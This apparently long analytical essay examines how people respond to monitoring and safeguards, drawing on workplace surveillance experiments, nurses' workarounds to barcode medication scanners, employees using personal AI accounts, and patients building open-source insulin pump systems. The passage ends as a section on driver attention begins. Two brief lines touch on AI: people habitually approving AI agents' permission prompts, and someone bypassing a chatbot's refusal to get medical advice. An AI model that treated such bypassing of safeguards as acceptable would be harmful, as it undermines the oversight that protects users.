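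Thiel and colleagues found the opposite, but the larger experiment deserves more weight because it had almost twenty times as many participants, who believed they were doing an ordinary job. Burbano and Chiles also gave a more specific warning, of an occasional check that might expose an invented survey, whereas Thiel and colleagues announced surveillance in general. People may cheat less when they think the monitoring could catch that form of cheating, and otherwise mainly notice that their employer distrusts them. Thiel and colleagues partly agree, saying that monitoring can deter specific acts such as theft by restaurant workers.

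### Work that nobody checks

Monitoring that improves one aspect of employees' work can worsen another. For *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Belot and Schröder hired students to identify euro coins, monitored their accuracy and penalised mistakes. They also recorded punctuality and theft, which carried no penalty. Monitoring made the work more accurate only when the penalties were harsh, but it made the students substantially less punctual whatever the penalty. Theft did not change, with 10% of participants stealing.

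This monitoring would have looked successful to an employer who checked only accuracy under harsh penalties. A seminar abstract from the Tinbergen Institute attributes the lateness to workers retaliating for being distrusted. They may have chosen lateness over theft because it is easier to excuse. A study that Siegel and colleagues cite found a simpler kind of displacement, in which employees concentrated on the monitored parts of their work and neglected the rest. Employees don't have to be resentful to do this if they have a sense of what their boss measures.

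In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the effect of distrust with a laboratory game. One player, the agent, decided how much money to give up, and the other, the principal, received twice that amount. Before the agent decided, the principal could either require a small minimum or leave the agent free. Most agents gave less when the principal required a minimum. Most of those who did said they saw the requirement as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom of choice.

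Control forced selfish agents to give something but made generous agents give less, so whether it benefited the principal depended on the size of the minimum and the mix of people. The principal learned nothing extra by imposing control, so the experiment shows that a restriction can reduce goodwill without any loss of privacy, though it may exaggerate how much. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated parts of the experiment with 476 participants for *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012) and again found that control reduced what people gave, but the effect was smaller and usually not large enough to make control ineffective.

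### Clean hands while the system counts

Healthcare workers often clean their hands less than half the times they should, which can spread infections to patients. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (2017), Staats, Dai and colleagues followed 71 hospital units where radio tags recorded whether individual staff cleaned their hands.

Compliance rose sharply when individual monitoring began. Over three and a half years, it kept rising for a time and then gradually declined. Units that had complied better beforehand improved more, so monitoring helped least in the units where patients most needed better compliance. When several units later stopped individual monitoring, their compliance fell below its pre-monitoring level.

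The early gains show that electronic monitoring can work well when it tracks one clearly defined act. Siegel and colleagues excluded hand hygiene studies from their analysis for that reason, so their near-zero average for performance does not apply here.

The fall in hand hygiene after monitoring ended is harder to explain. Staff may have come to clean their hands because the system was recording them, and lost that reason when it stopped. This would fit Thiel and colleagues' argument that monitoring shifts responsibility away from the person. Staff may also have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that managers no longer cared about hand hygiene. Or hospitals may have stopped monitoring some units partly because commitment there was already weakening. Whatever the reason, a hospital that tries such a system for a year and then drops it could leave patients less protected than before. Unlike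 the medication scanners that nurses sometimes work around, the monitoring only recorded what staff did and did not block their work.

### Simulated work and damaged recorders

Some employees interfere with the monitoring. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people from its wealth and investment management business after reviewing allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. Bloomberg reported the dismissals, citing the bank's disclosures to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokerage firms.

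Employees may fake activity to hide idleness, but they may also do it to avoid being flagged during legitimate work away from the keyboard, such as reading a printed document or thinking through a problem. Software that treats every pause as idleness wrongly flags this work. Dismissing employees for faking activity deters both groups but does not correct the measurement.

Police officers in Los Angeles tampered with a recording system that served much like a safeguard, since its recordings help establish what happened when officers and the public give conflicting accounts. In 2014 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that inspectors had found parts missing from the voice-recording equipment in about half of the roughly 80 patrol cars in one division. Senior officials chose not to investigate who was responsible. They issued warnings and introduced equipment checks at the start and end of each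 shift, which made tampering easier to notice but left the motives unknown. Some officers may have wanted private conversations in the car, and others may have wanted no record of how they treated people. Only the first is a legitimate need, and the system could meet it by recording only during encounters with the public.

Employees can also avoid monitoring without breaking any rule. In *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* (Jean, 2022), Johnathan Williams, who manages a Love's truck stop in Laramie, Wyoming, said that mechanics tend to go straight to the bathroom after finishing a job. Some employees, including some of the best workers, had said that constant recording put them under undue pressure. Williams also saw a benefit for employees, because a recording can prove they were at work when the time clock failed to register it.

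These cases fit the prediction that people who cannot switch monitoring off will find another response. They do not show how common such responses are, because employers learn only of the employees they catch. The compliance budget could still be right about most people, who may dislike monitoring and do nothing about it.

### Personal AI accounts at work

Employees can also move part of their work to a tool their employer does not monitor. An employer's AI system may log conversations and block confidential material, but a personal account on a public chatbot bypasses both controls. Companies often call this "shadow AI", a term that covers everything from checking grammar to uploading a client's financial records.

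*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the consulting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees surveyed, 58% regularly used AI at work. Almost half admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, including uploading sensitive company information to free public tools, and 57% said they had hidden their use of AI and presented AI-generated work as their own.

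The survey covers many occupations and countries, which makes it more useful than figures from companies that sell software for blocking AI tools, although KPMG sells advice on AI. It took place around the end of 2024, and AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the proportions may have changed. It also counts breaches of policy rather than use of personal accounts, and an employee can break a policy while using an approved tool.

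Monitoring, bans and the appeal of better tools could each lead employees to use personal accounts. Employees may hide their AI use because they fear monitoring, but they may also want credit for the work or worry about seeming replaceable. Bans cannot be the whole explanation. Only 40% of employees in the survey said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so many had no clear rule to break.

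There is better evidence that employees want the tools for their work. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces. Where employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 83% of workers had used them, compared with 47% where employers did not. The study measured adoption, not evasion, so some of that 47% will have had permission and others may have had employers who took no position.

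Bans make some people look for a way around them. After Italy's data protection authority took action against ChatGPT in spring 2023, OpenAI blocked access from the country for about a month. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky examined the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions. The block applied to a whole country, but one would expect similar effects if an employer suddenly removed a tool that people needed for their work.

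None of these studies compares employees whose AI tools are equally good but logged to different degrees, so the effect of monitoring itself remains unknown. If employees mainly want a capable assistant, a good approved tool should bring most of them back, even with logging. If they mainly want to keep their questions private, for example because a question might reveal that they do not understand their job, a better model will not bring them back while their manager can read the log.

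The amount of protection lost is also unclear. In 2023 Samsung discovered that staff had uploaded sensitive source code to ChatGPT, and it banned generative AI tools on company devices. A company that detects such an upload on its own network can at least find out what was disclosed, but it usually cannot when an employee uses a personal account on a private phone. Unlike consumers who leave a monitored chatbot, employees who switch to private accounts also expose information about colleagues and customers, who had no say in the decision.

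## Nurses and the scanners that check medication

On many hospital wards, nurses must scan a drug before they give it, and the scan can stop them from giving it. Unlike a hand-hygiene monitor, a scanner that rejects a drug leaves the nurse with a problem to solve while the patient waits.

Hospitals have good reason to check drugs when nurses give them, because the nurse is usually the last person who could notice a mistake. *Efficiency and Usability of a Near Field Communication-Enabled Tablet for Medication Administration* cites estimates that about a third of the harm from drugs in hospitals arises when staff give them, and that staff catch less than 2% of it in time.

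### How the check works

Barcode-assisted medication administration connects a scanner to the patient's electronic medication record, which lists the drugs a doctor has ordered. The computer often sits on a wheeled cart that also holds the drugs. The order of the steps varies between hospitals, but typically the nurse:

1. scans a personal identity badge to open the system
2. collects the drugs and compares their labels with the record
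3. scans the barcode on each drug
4. scans the barcode on the patient's wristband
5. gives the drugs and records having done so.

The software compares the scans with the doctor's order to confirm what nurses call the five rights: the right patient, drug, dose, route (by mouth or by injection, for instance) and time. If something does not match, the software sounds or displays an alert. The nurse can then correct the mistake, or override the alert and enter a reason. Nurses can also override the system when a barcode is missing or will not scan, so that a torn label does not prevent a patient from being treated.

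### Fifteen workarounds

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, examined how staff at five American hospitals used these scanners between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give drugs, interviewed staff, attended meetings about the scanners, took part in one hospital's formal review of what could go wrong, and analysed a month of override records.

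Researchers identified 15 types of workaround for the scanners, in which staff skipped steps, did them out of order or added steps of their own. Some nurses printed extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them to carts, doorjambs and supply cupboards, or wore them on their sleeves. Others carried several patients' scanned drugs at once. When a dose came in several packets, some scanned one packet repeatedly and assumed the rest were identical.

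The researchers also found 31 types of causes, including dead batteries, lost wireless connections and wristbands that patients had chewed. Sometimes a second label reminding staff to scan a drug's barcode covered the barcode itself.

A nurse's sensible wish to let a patient sleep can lead to an error. If the patient's wristband is under the blankets, the nurse may skip scanning it before starting an intravenous drug, or scan a copy kept elsewhere. The software can then confirm at most that the drug matches the copied barcode, and it will not detect that the nurse is at the wrong bed. Some nurses also muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients, which meant that they could miss a warning about any of the five rights.

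In another case, the cart is too big for the room or has to stay plugged in, so the nurse leaves it in the corridor, scans the drugs there and takes only the scanner to the bedside. The nurse still scans the wristband, but if the drug is meant for someone else, the alert appears on a screen in the corridor, where the nurse cannot see it. The nurse may also record the drugs as given before entering the room, so if the patient then refuses a tablet, the record is wrong.

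Most workarounds had several causes, and most causes could lead to more than one workaround. Koppel and colleagues linked the failure to scan a drug to 19 of the 31 causes, so replacing every battery would still leave 18. They did not measure how many errors resulted from the workarounds.

### The reasons nurses gave

The override records came from four of the hospitals in December 2005. Nurses overrode the drug check in 31,772 of 307,698 medication administrations (10.3%) and the patient check in 6,035 of the 142,203 times they had to identify a patient (4.2%). The system prompted nurses for a reason each time. The table lists some of those reasons, but the categories overlap, so adding the counts would not give a correct total.

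| Reason | Patient checks overridden | Drug checks overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode would not scan, no cause given | 318 | 24,620 |
| Barcode missing or unreadable | 3,631 | 5,062 |
| Dead battery or other equipment failure | 1,334 | 575 |
| Patient asleep, agitated, showering or otherwise unavailable | 98 | 29 |
| Scanning slower or harder than another method | 12 | 35 |
| No need to scan | 1 | 3 |

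Nurses attributed almost all the trouble to barcodes and equipment. The largest figure may be too high, because a nurse who never tried to scan a drug could also report that it would not scan. Some of the most effective workarounds also don't appear in the records. A nurse who scans a copy of a wristband from the side of a cart leaves a perfect record, which is as misleading as the audit trail of the man who borrowed his colleagues' passwords. Koppel and colleagues warn that override counts do not show how often workarounds happen.

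The alerts did help nurses at these hospitals, who changed the drug or the patient after 23,828 of them in the year from June 2006, or about 2,000 a month. But in December 2005 alone, nurses overrode the system nearly 38,000 times. If those periods were typical, there were about 19 overrides for every correction nurses made after an alert. The scanners could also make similar beeps for accepted and wrong scans. Under these conditions, a nurse could easily come to treat a rejected scan as another equipment fault, much as programmers come to approve an AI agent's permission prompts out of habit.

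### Workarounds, errors and workload

*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 administrations, or 62.7%. Three pharmacy students collected the data by accompanying 272 nurses at four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The nurses knew they were being observed but not exactly what the students were recording. The most common workaround was not scanning at all. In many other cases the patient was not wearing a wristband, so there was nothing to scan.

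*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same observations, found that errors were more common when nurses used a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06). The 2020 paper found that workarounds were more common when there were six or more patients per nurse than when there were five or fewer (adjusted odds ratio 5.61).

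The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. With six or more patients per nurse, the students saw 2,221 administrations with a workaround and 405 without, which gives odds of about 5.5. With five or fewer patients, they saw 1,412 with and 1,755 without, or odds of about 0.8. Dividing 5.5 by 0.8 gives an odds ratio of roughly 6.8. The adjusted figure of 5.61 comes from a statistical model that allowed for other differences, such as ward type, time of day and kind of drug. That estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2.9 to 10.8.

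Workarounds occurred in 85% of administrations with the higher number of patients and 45% with the lower, so they were a little less than twice as common, even though the odds ratio was 5.61. The odds ratio for errors, 3.06, is also larger than the ratio of the error rates. If nurses made errors in 5% of administrations without a workaround (a figure chosen only for illustration), an odds ratio of 3.06 would imply errors in about 14% of those with one.

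Neither ratio proves that the workarounds caused the errors. A rushed nurse may skip the scan and also forget a drug, without the first causing the second. This is a serious possibility because 78% of the errors the students saw were omissions, in which the patient did not get a drug at all, whereas scanning is best at catching a wrong drug in the nurse's hand. A drug missing from the cart could also lead to both an improvised procedure and a missed dose. Some of the association may still be causal, particularly for the 8% of errors in which a patient received a drug nobody had ordered.

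The evidence on workload has a similar weakness. Nurses averaged four and five patients at two of the hospitals and six and seven at the others, and all four hospitals used different software, so differences between hospitals may explain part of the apparent effect of workload. Timing gives some support to workload as a cause, since the odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high in the evening round as in the morning. But workarounds were more likely on Saturdays than on Sundays, which does not fit well with the researchers' explanation that weekdays are busier. Neither the number of drugs each patient needed nor the nurse's experience made a clear difference.

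### The same cart, a decade later

Many of the faults that Koppel and colleagues described were still present in newer systems. In *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021) studied two wards of a Norwegian hospital that had introduced scanning between 2017 and 2019. They watched 44 nurses give 884 medications to 213 patients. The nurses left 29% of the medications and 20% of the patients' wristbands unscanned.

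Laptop batteries were low in 13% of the observations. The scanners were wired to the laptops, and nurses often left the bulky cart in the corridor when they had only one or two drugs to give. They also went back and forth to a distant medication room for items missing from the cart, some of them too large for its drawers.

The 29% figure overstates how careless the nurses were. Only 688 of the 884 medications had a barcode, and the nurses scanned 625 of those, or 91%. About three-quarters of the drugs they didn't scan had no barcode. But some nurses said they were using the scanner because someone was watching, and several admitted that they did not use it every day, so the usual scanning rate was probably lower.

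*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 qualitative studies from six countries. All 11 reported barriers to scanning, and eight reported workarounds. The barriers included screens that needed too many clicks, software that timed out, too few devices and constant interruptions. The review is not fully independent of the earlier evidence, because one of the eight studies is by Koppel and colleagues. Its literature search ended in November 2022.

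### Conscientious nurses

Koppel and colleagues list 31 causes of workarounds, and none is a wish for privacy, although the system identifies each nurse by badge and stores every override. Nurses mostly complained about problems that would have annoyed them just as much if nobody had looked at the data. Koppel and colleagues also say that none of the workarounds was malicious. Their methods were unlikely to expose a nurse who was stealing drugs, because few would do so while a researcher was present, but the faults they documented are enough to explain why honest nurses bypassed the scanner.

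Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *“I know I shouldn't but …” the inevitable tension of using workarounds*, give a fuller account of such nurses' motives. They spent all or part of 91 shifts on six wards of two Australian hospitals and interviewed 45 nurses about electronic medication systems in general, not just scanners. Many nurses considered workarounds part of being a good nurse, someone who works efficiently, puts patients first and helps colleagues. Medication safety rules required nurses to take the computer cart to the bedside, but one nurse left it at the door of an isolation room because taking it inside could spread drug-resistant bacteria.

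Some rules required a second nurse to witness a drug being given. One nurse took it as a compliment when a colleague signed without watching, because it showed trust. Others felt guilty and called their own shortcuts "naughty" or "dodgy". They also believed that managers ignored workarounds that kept the ward running but would blame the nurse if a patient came to harm. One nurse told an interviewer that they never used workarounds, although the researchers had seen them do it. People who start with nothing to hide can thus end up hiding their workarounds, which makes the hospital less likely to learn which rule or machine needs fixing.

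Being seen by colleagues did matter in one respect. At one of the hospitals, a warning about overdue drugs appeared next to the patient's name on the ward list, where colleagues could easily work out which nurse was responsible. Nurses there described stress and a sense of failure, and some marked drugs as "delayed" to clear the warning. At the other hospital, the warning appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, and nurses generally found it a useful reminder. Contextual integrity would predict this difference, but teams of nurses at the second hospital also shared responsibility for patients, so a late drug reflected less on any one person. Kuitunen and colleagues similarly list comparing individual nurses' scanning performance as a barrier to scanner use. A manager who responds to low scanning rates by publicly ranking nurses could give them a new reason to falsify the record.

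### Scanning still prevents errors

Even so, hospitals with scanners generally make fewer medication errors. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) summarises four systematic reviews, which suggest that scanning may reduce errors in the drug, dose, patient or route but has little effect on timing. Results varied considerably between studies. Most of the research comes from the United States, where hospitals more often supply drugs in single-dose packs.

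The study of the tablet-based system cites an earlier finding that scanning combined with electronic records cut non-timing errors by 41% and potential harm from drugs by 51%. Some of that benefit may have come from the electronic records. An older review, described by van der Veen (2018) in *Information technology and medication safety*, found that errors fell in three studies after hospitals introduced scanners and rose in one, mainly because of more wrong doses and wrong times. The reasons given for the rise included poor training and workarounds.

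In Norway, scanning stopped nurses from giving a wrong drug to 11 of the 213 patients, about 5%, on wards where more than half the patients' medication rounds departed from hospital policy in some way. Scanners can therefore protect patients even when nurses only partly use them. Studies of scanning's benefits probably include many workarounds already, so the benefits they measure may be well below what scanning could achieve if nurses were able to scan every drug and every wristband.

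### Better equipment and more staff

Koppel and colleagues report that changes to the scanners and to hospital policy reduced several workarounds, and that training helped staff use the equipment more efficiently. One group of hospitals replaced the batteries in all its machines. They do not report how much workarounds fell, so the paper supports redesign in general without showing which change reduced workarounds most.

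In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, a focus-group study at a children's hospital, pharmacists found scanning easier when more barcodes worked and they could move scanners between workstations. They also felt that scanning saved time when it replaced a manual check by a colleague. According to the compliance budget, replacing the manual check should be especially useful because it removes one demand on staff when another is added. *Medication administration errors for older people in long-term residential care* found little sign of unsafe workarounds with a scanning system designed for care homes, though care homes differ from hospital wards.

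Mulac and colleagues recommend a lightweight cart with a mobile device, and want drug manufacturers to print barcodes on the packaging of each dose. Most of the unscanned drugs in their study had no barcode, so adding barcodes would probably do more than the cart to raise the scanning rate for drugs. The cart would mainly help nurses scan patients' wristbands.

Equipment problems do not fully explain why nurses bypass scanners. Grailey, Hussain and Wylleman (2023), in *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff*, compared wards in a London hospital that had similar patients and workloads but different scanning rates. Nurses on wards with high and low rates described the same barriers, which suggests that a team's habits and sense of accountability affect whether nurses put up with a slow scanner or bypass it.

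It is also unclear how much extra staff would help. Van der Veen and colleagues suggest that hospitals could employ pharmacy technicians solely to give out drugs. Research in the United States and Britain indicates that this is feasible, but it could be expensive, and technicians would know less about each patient's condition. Van der Veen and colleagues call for controlled trials of the idea. Their study compared nurses who already had different numbers of patients, and did not test whether nurses scan more when a hospital gives them fewer patients.

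## People with diabetes who modify their own insulin pumps

Some people with type 1 diabetes have linked an insulin pump to a glucose sensor with software that no regulator had reviewed. They took a risk comparable to that of nurses who skip a scan, but with their own health rather than someone else's. Most of the evidence suggests that the pump users' blood glucose improved.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it as a drug. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which in severe cases leads to confusion, seizures or death. Too little can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The right dose changes with meals, exercise and illness.

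### What the pumps and sensors lacked

An insulin pump is a small computerised device that delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin. It supplies a steady background dose, and the wearer adds more for meals. A continuous glucose monitor uses a sensor on the body to send a new reading every few minutes. A dosing algorithm uses these readings to predict glucose levels and raise or lower the pump's insulin delivery. If glucose is falling while the wearer sleeps, for instance, the software can cut the background dose. The patients' systems repeat this every five minutes, according to touchENDOCRINOLOGY's *Martin de Bock, ADA 2022*, though in the usual version users must still enter their meals.

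Before companies sold automated insulin systems, patients could get a pump and a sensor but had to work out their insulin doses themselves, day and night. Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, developed software with her partner to link the two devices. The Hospitalist (2022) reports that they made the code open-source in 2015. Other developers created Loop, a second system that runs on an iPhone. Patients and their families shared instructions online under the slogan "We Are Not Waiting", and they used pumps in ways the makers had not approved.

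The safeguard these patients bypassed was regulatory review, which exists to establish that devices are safe, including when they work together. They needed a function that the approved products lacked, and privacy had little to do with it. Companies later sold that function, which is good evidence that the need was legitimate. Building and maintaining a system spares people many small decisions every day, but it takes time, so the patients were not simply avoiding effort.

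### The CREATE trial

Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tested one of these systems in the randomised CREATE trial, reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*. They recruited 48 children aged 7 to 15 and 49 people aged 16 to 70, and assigned 44 of the 97 to an open-source system and 53 to a pump and sensor without automated dosing.

The main measure was the share of time glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, the usual target range. By the last two weeks of the 24-week trial, it had risen from 61.2% to 71.2% in the open-source group and fallen from 57.7% to 54.5% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (plausible range 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes more in range each day. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. Two people in the open-source group withdrew because of connection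 problems.

The trial shows that automation helps people who already have a pump and a sensor, but not that a homemade system is better than a commercial one. Martin de Bock, who presented the findings at a conference, said they were "like every other automated insulin delivery trial you've seen", Medicine Matters reports. Participants used a modified version of the software with a pump that was not yet on the market, so the trial provides little evidence about the mistakes people might make when they assemble a system alone. All the participants had used a pump for at least six months, but most were new to automated delivery, according to The Hospitalist, so the trial did not rely on enthusiasts.

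The trial then continued for another 24 weeks, with the comparison group also using the open-source system. Over the whole period, time in range was 12.2 points higher with automation than without it, and no one had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. Six people withdrew, three of them because of hardware problems. By then the participants had used the system for a combined total of only about 60 years, so the true rate of severe hypoglycaemia could still be as high as about five cases per 100 years of use.

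### Longer use in ordinary life

Three studies observed people outside a trial. Lum, Bailey and colleagues tracked new Loop users in the United States, some as young as one year old (*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, 2021). Liarakos, Crabtree and colleagues examined the records of British adults using several open-source systems (*Long-term improvements in glycemia and user-reported outcomes*, 2025). Hejla, Hawke and colleagues compared young people in Vancouver who used open-source systems with 55 others who used a commercial one (*Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, 2026).

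| Study | Open-source users | Follow-up | Severe hypoglycaemia | Ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lum and colleagues | 558 | Up to 6 months | 51 episodes in 35 people | None confirmed |
| Liarakos and colleagues | 81 | 1.7 years on average | 3 episodes in 2 of the 60 people with full data | One admission for high glucose, ketoacidosis or both |
| Hejla and colleagues | 143 | Up to 18 months | One person | None |

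Loop users' average time in range rose from 67% to 73%. In Vancouver, Hejla and colleagues found that time in range was about the same with open-source systems as with the commercial one. One person using the commercial system also had severe hypoglycaemia. But by 18 months they had sensor data from only 30 open-source users and 33 commercial users, so a difference of about six percentage points in either direction remains possible.

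The 51 severe lows among Loop users amount to 18.7 per 100 years of use, a higher rate than studies of commercial systems had reported. Lum and colleagues attribute only one to Loop. They suggest that weekly reminders led participants to report more episodes, or that these people were already at higher risk. In the three months before they enrolled, participants had reported such lows at a rate of 181 per 100 years. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers reviewed each later episode against a strict definition but accepted participants' recollections of the earlier ones. Some people may also have started using Loop because they had just had a bad few months.

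People who had trouble early on and gave up may be missing from all three studies. Lum and colleagues left out 241 of the 799 new users who enrolled, nearly always because they provided too little data. Eighteen of the 102 British adults had no follow-up, and Hejla and colleagues included only young people who had used their system for at least six months.

The users were also unusual. Among Loop users who gave their household income, 70% reported $100,000 a year or more, and most already had good glucose control. The Vancouver patients had a clinic that built and supported their systems, and Hejla and colleagues call the study population "tech-savvy". In *Fully closed-loop systems*, a review co-written by Lewis, Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that only technically skilled people can use these systems, because many users without a technical background have built them with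 the community's help. Both accounts may be right, since a person can manage without programming skills and still need time, money and support.

Some of the danger comes from automating insulin delivery, whoever writes the software. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (2025), a review of randomised trials, reported eight cases of ketoacidosis among 519 young people. Seven of the cases were in the groups using automated delivery.

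### An overdose and a security recall

In May 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients against unauthorised diabetes devices after a report of an insulin overdose. The patient had used an unauthorised device to convert an approved sensor's signal into glucose values, which an unauthorised dosing system then used to set insulin doses. According to Health Data Management's *FDA issues warning about use of diabetes management devices*, the agency could not tell whether the glucose values were wrong or the dosing software had misread the signal. The Los Angeles Times reported that the patient needed medical attention but survived.

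This single report shows what can go wrong when nobody has tested two devices together. It cannot establish how common such overdoses are, because nobody knows how many went unreported or exactly how many people were using these systems. The FDA acknowledged that patients built their own systems out of preference or because of cost, and advised those worried about cost to talk to their doctors and insurers.

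In June 2019 Medtronic recalled some of its older pumps because a stranger nearby could connect to them wirelessly and change their settings. The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) explains that an attacker could make a pump deliver too much insulin or stop delivering it. Medtronic could not fix the fault with an update, so it offered replacements. About 4,000 US patients may have had an affected pump, according to the American College of Physicians' *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019), but the FDA knew of nobody who had been harmed.

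The first Loop users had relied on Medtronic pumps that accepted unsecured commands. This left the pumps vulnerable to strangers but also let patients automate their dosing, so anyone running a homemade system could lose automated dosing by switching to a more secure pump. Following the FDA's advice to connect affected pumps only to Medtronic's own products would have had the same effect. People kept using homemade systems after the recall, partly because another maker's pump had become an option that April. Of the new users in Lum and colleagues' study, who enrolled between January and August 2019, 90% used only that pump.

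### From the patients' app to an approved product

In 2018 a non-profit called Tidepool set out to get a version of Loop approved. Its founder, Howard Look, told MedTech Dive that several people there, and his daughter, had used the homemade version since about 2016. Tidepool planned to support its application with data Lum and colleagues were collecting. The FDA received the application by the end of 2020 and cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023, according to a summary on Stanford Health Care's website. The clearance covers people aged six and over with a prescription.

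The app still needed a pump, and Tidepool depended on manufacturers to supply it. DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop* reports that Medtronic and Tidepool gave up developing one together, and that Insulet, whose pump most of the new Loop users wore, put its resources into its own automated system. Tidepool now licenses the app to Sequel Med Tech, which sells it as twiist Loop. The FDA had meanwhile begun to authorise pumps and sensors that patients could combine as they chose. This approach met the need that had led patients to work around the FDA's review, while keeping the review in place.

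According to Hejla and colleagues, the American Diabetes Association and its European counterpart now recommend that clinicians support patients who choose open-source systems. Individual professionals still worry about legal liability. *Balancing continuity of care and liability concerns* (Elezzabi, 2025) describes one such case at a Canadian pharmacy.

The evidence is mixed on whether people have less reason to build their own systems once a commercial one offers the missing function. In China, where no commercial automated system was available, patients and hospitals depended entirely on homemade ones, according to *Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic Control*. But people still use open-source systems in countries that have commercial ones. Some want finer control over the settings. Others want to stop announcing their meals, which Lal and colleagues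 say no commercial system is yet cleared to allow. They report early results from a trial in which adults who stopped announcing meals to an open-source system spent 66% of the time with their glucose in range, compared with 69% for those who continued.

### Why it turned out well

The patients took the risk themselves, could see the effect of each adjustment within minutes, belonged to a community that checked the software, and kept most of the approved equipment, though these conditions did not contribute equally.

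The fact that users took the risk themselves probably contributed least. It gave them a reason to be careful, but it could not reveal a fault in the software. Glucose also improved among the 236 Loop users under 14, whose parents presumably decided to take the risk for them. Who takes the risk matters more to the ethics of the case, because an adult has a stronger claim to take a chance with their own pump than a nurse has with a patient's medication.

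The constant readings probably contributed most. They let the software correct a small error at the next adjustment and let the wearer notice when it didn't. People also kept the systems running. Half of the Loop users who provided data for the full six months wore their sensors at least 96% of the time, and the software was typically adjusting their insulin at least 83% of the time. Coverage was much better than with the sensor mattresses in the Chinese housing complex, which many residents unplugged on ordinary nights. By contrast, someone who gets medical information by bypassing a chatbot's refusal has no sensor to show that the answer was wrong.

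Glucose readings don't help when they are false, and by the time they reveal a serious software fault, the pump may already have delivered the insulin. One of the British adults stopped using an open-source system after interference from an app made it give too much insulin, though this didn't cause severe hypoglycaemia. The community's checks matter for faults like this. Anyone can inspect the code, and developers publish known problems and their fixes. No study has compared homemade systems with and without such scrutiny, and commercial systems do about as well with secret algorithms. But a company has its own testers and must satisfy a regulator, while people who build their own systems have no official support line and mostly depend on one another.

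Most patients changed what controlled the pump but kept pumps and sensors that manufacturers had tested and regulators had reviewed individually. The patient whose overdose led to the FDA's warning had also replaced the part that turned the sensor's signal into a glucose reading, so the reading may have been wrong too.

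## Drivers and the systems that check their attention

Patients bypassed the review of insulin systems for years before the FDA cleared a version of their software. In the 1970s, American drivers complained to Congress about a safeguard they disliked and were rid of it in little more than a year.

From August 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, required a seat-belt interlock in cars of the 1974 model year. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), the car would start only if the driver had sat down and either latched the belts or pulled them out by more than four inches. An alarm sounded if the belts came undone during the trip. Drivers had found simple ways to defeat earlier belt reminders, and the interlock was meant to prevent the two most popular.

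Marist Poll reports that only 11% to 14% of Americans wore seat belts at the time, so the interlock disrupted most people's habits. An editorial in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet described "the largest group of complaints since the elimination of the front vent window". People wore their belts more in cars with interlocks than in cars with reminders or neither. But Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars* recounts that Congress ended the requirement in October 1974 after receiving many complaints. Congress also barred NHTSA from requiring continuous warning buzzers, a milder measure. Three decades later, the law still allowed the agency only to urge carmakers to install better belt reminders.

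Loss of privacy cannot explain drivers' anger at the seat-belt interlock, because it did not report to anyone whether they had buckled up. Many drivers felt controlled, which fits reactance theory, but having to buckle up just to move a car down the driveway was also inconvenient.

By the early 2000s about three in four Americans wore seat belts. The National Academies credit the belts' proven benefits, better design and especially laws backed by aggressive enforcement. Fines restrict freedom too, so people do not resist every restriction forever. How a safeguard restricts them also matters. In a later study described in The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, about 80% of participants accepted an interlock on the gearshift, but only 32% favoured one on the ignition, even though both would stop an unbelted driver from setting off.

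### Why partly automated cars need attentive drivers

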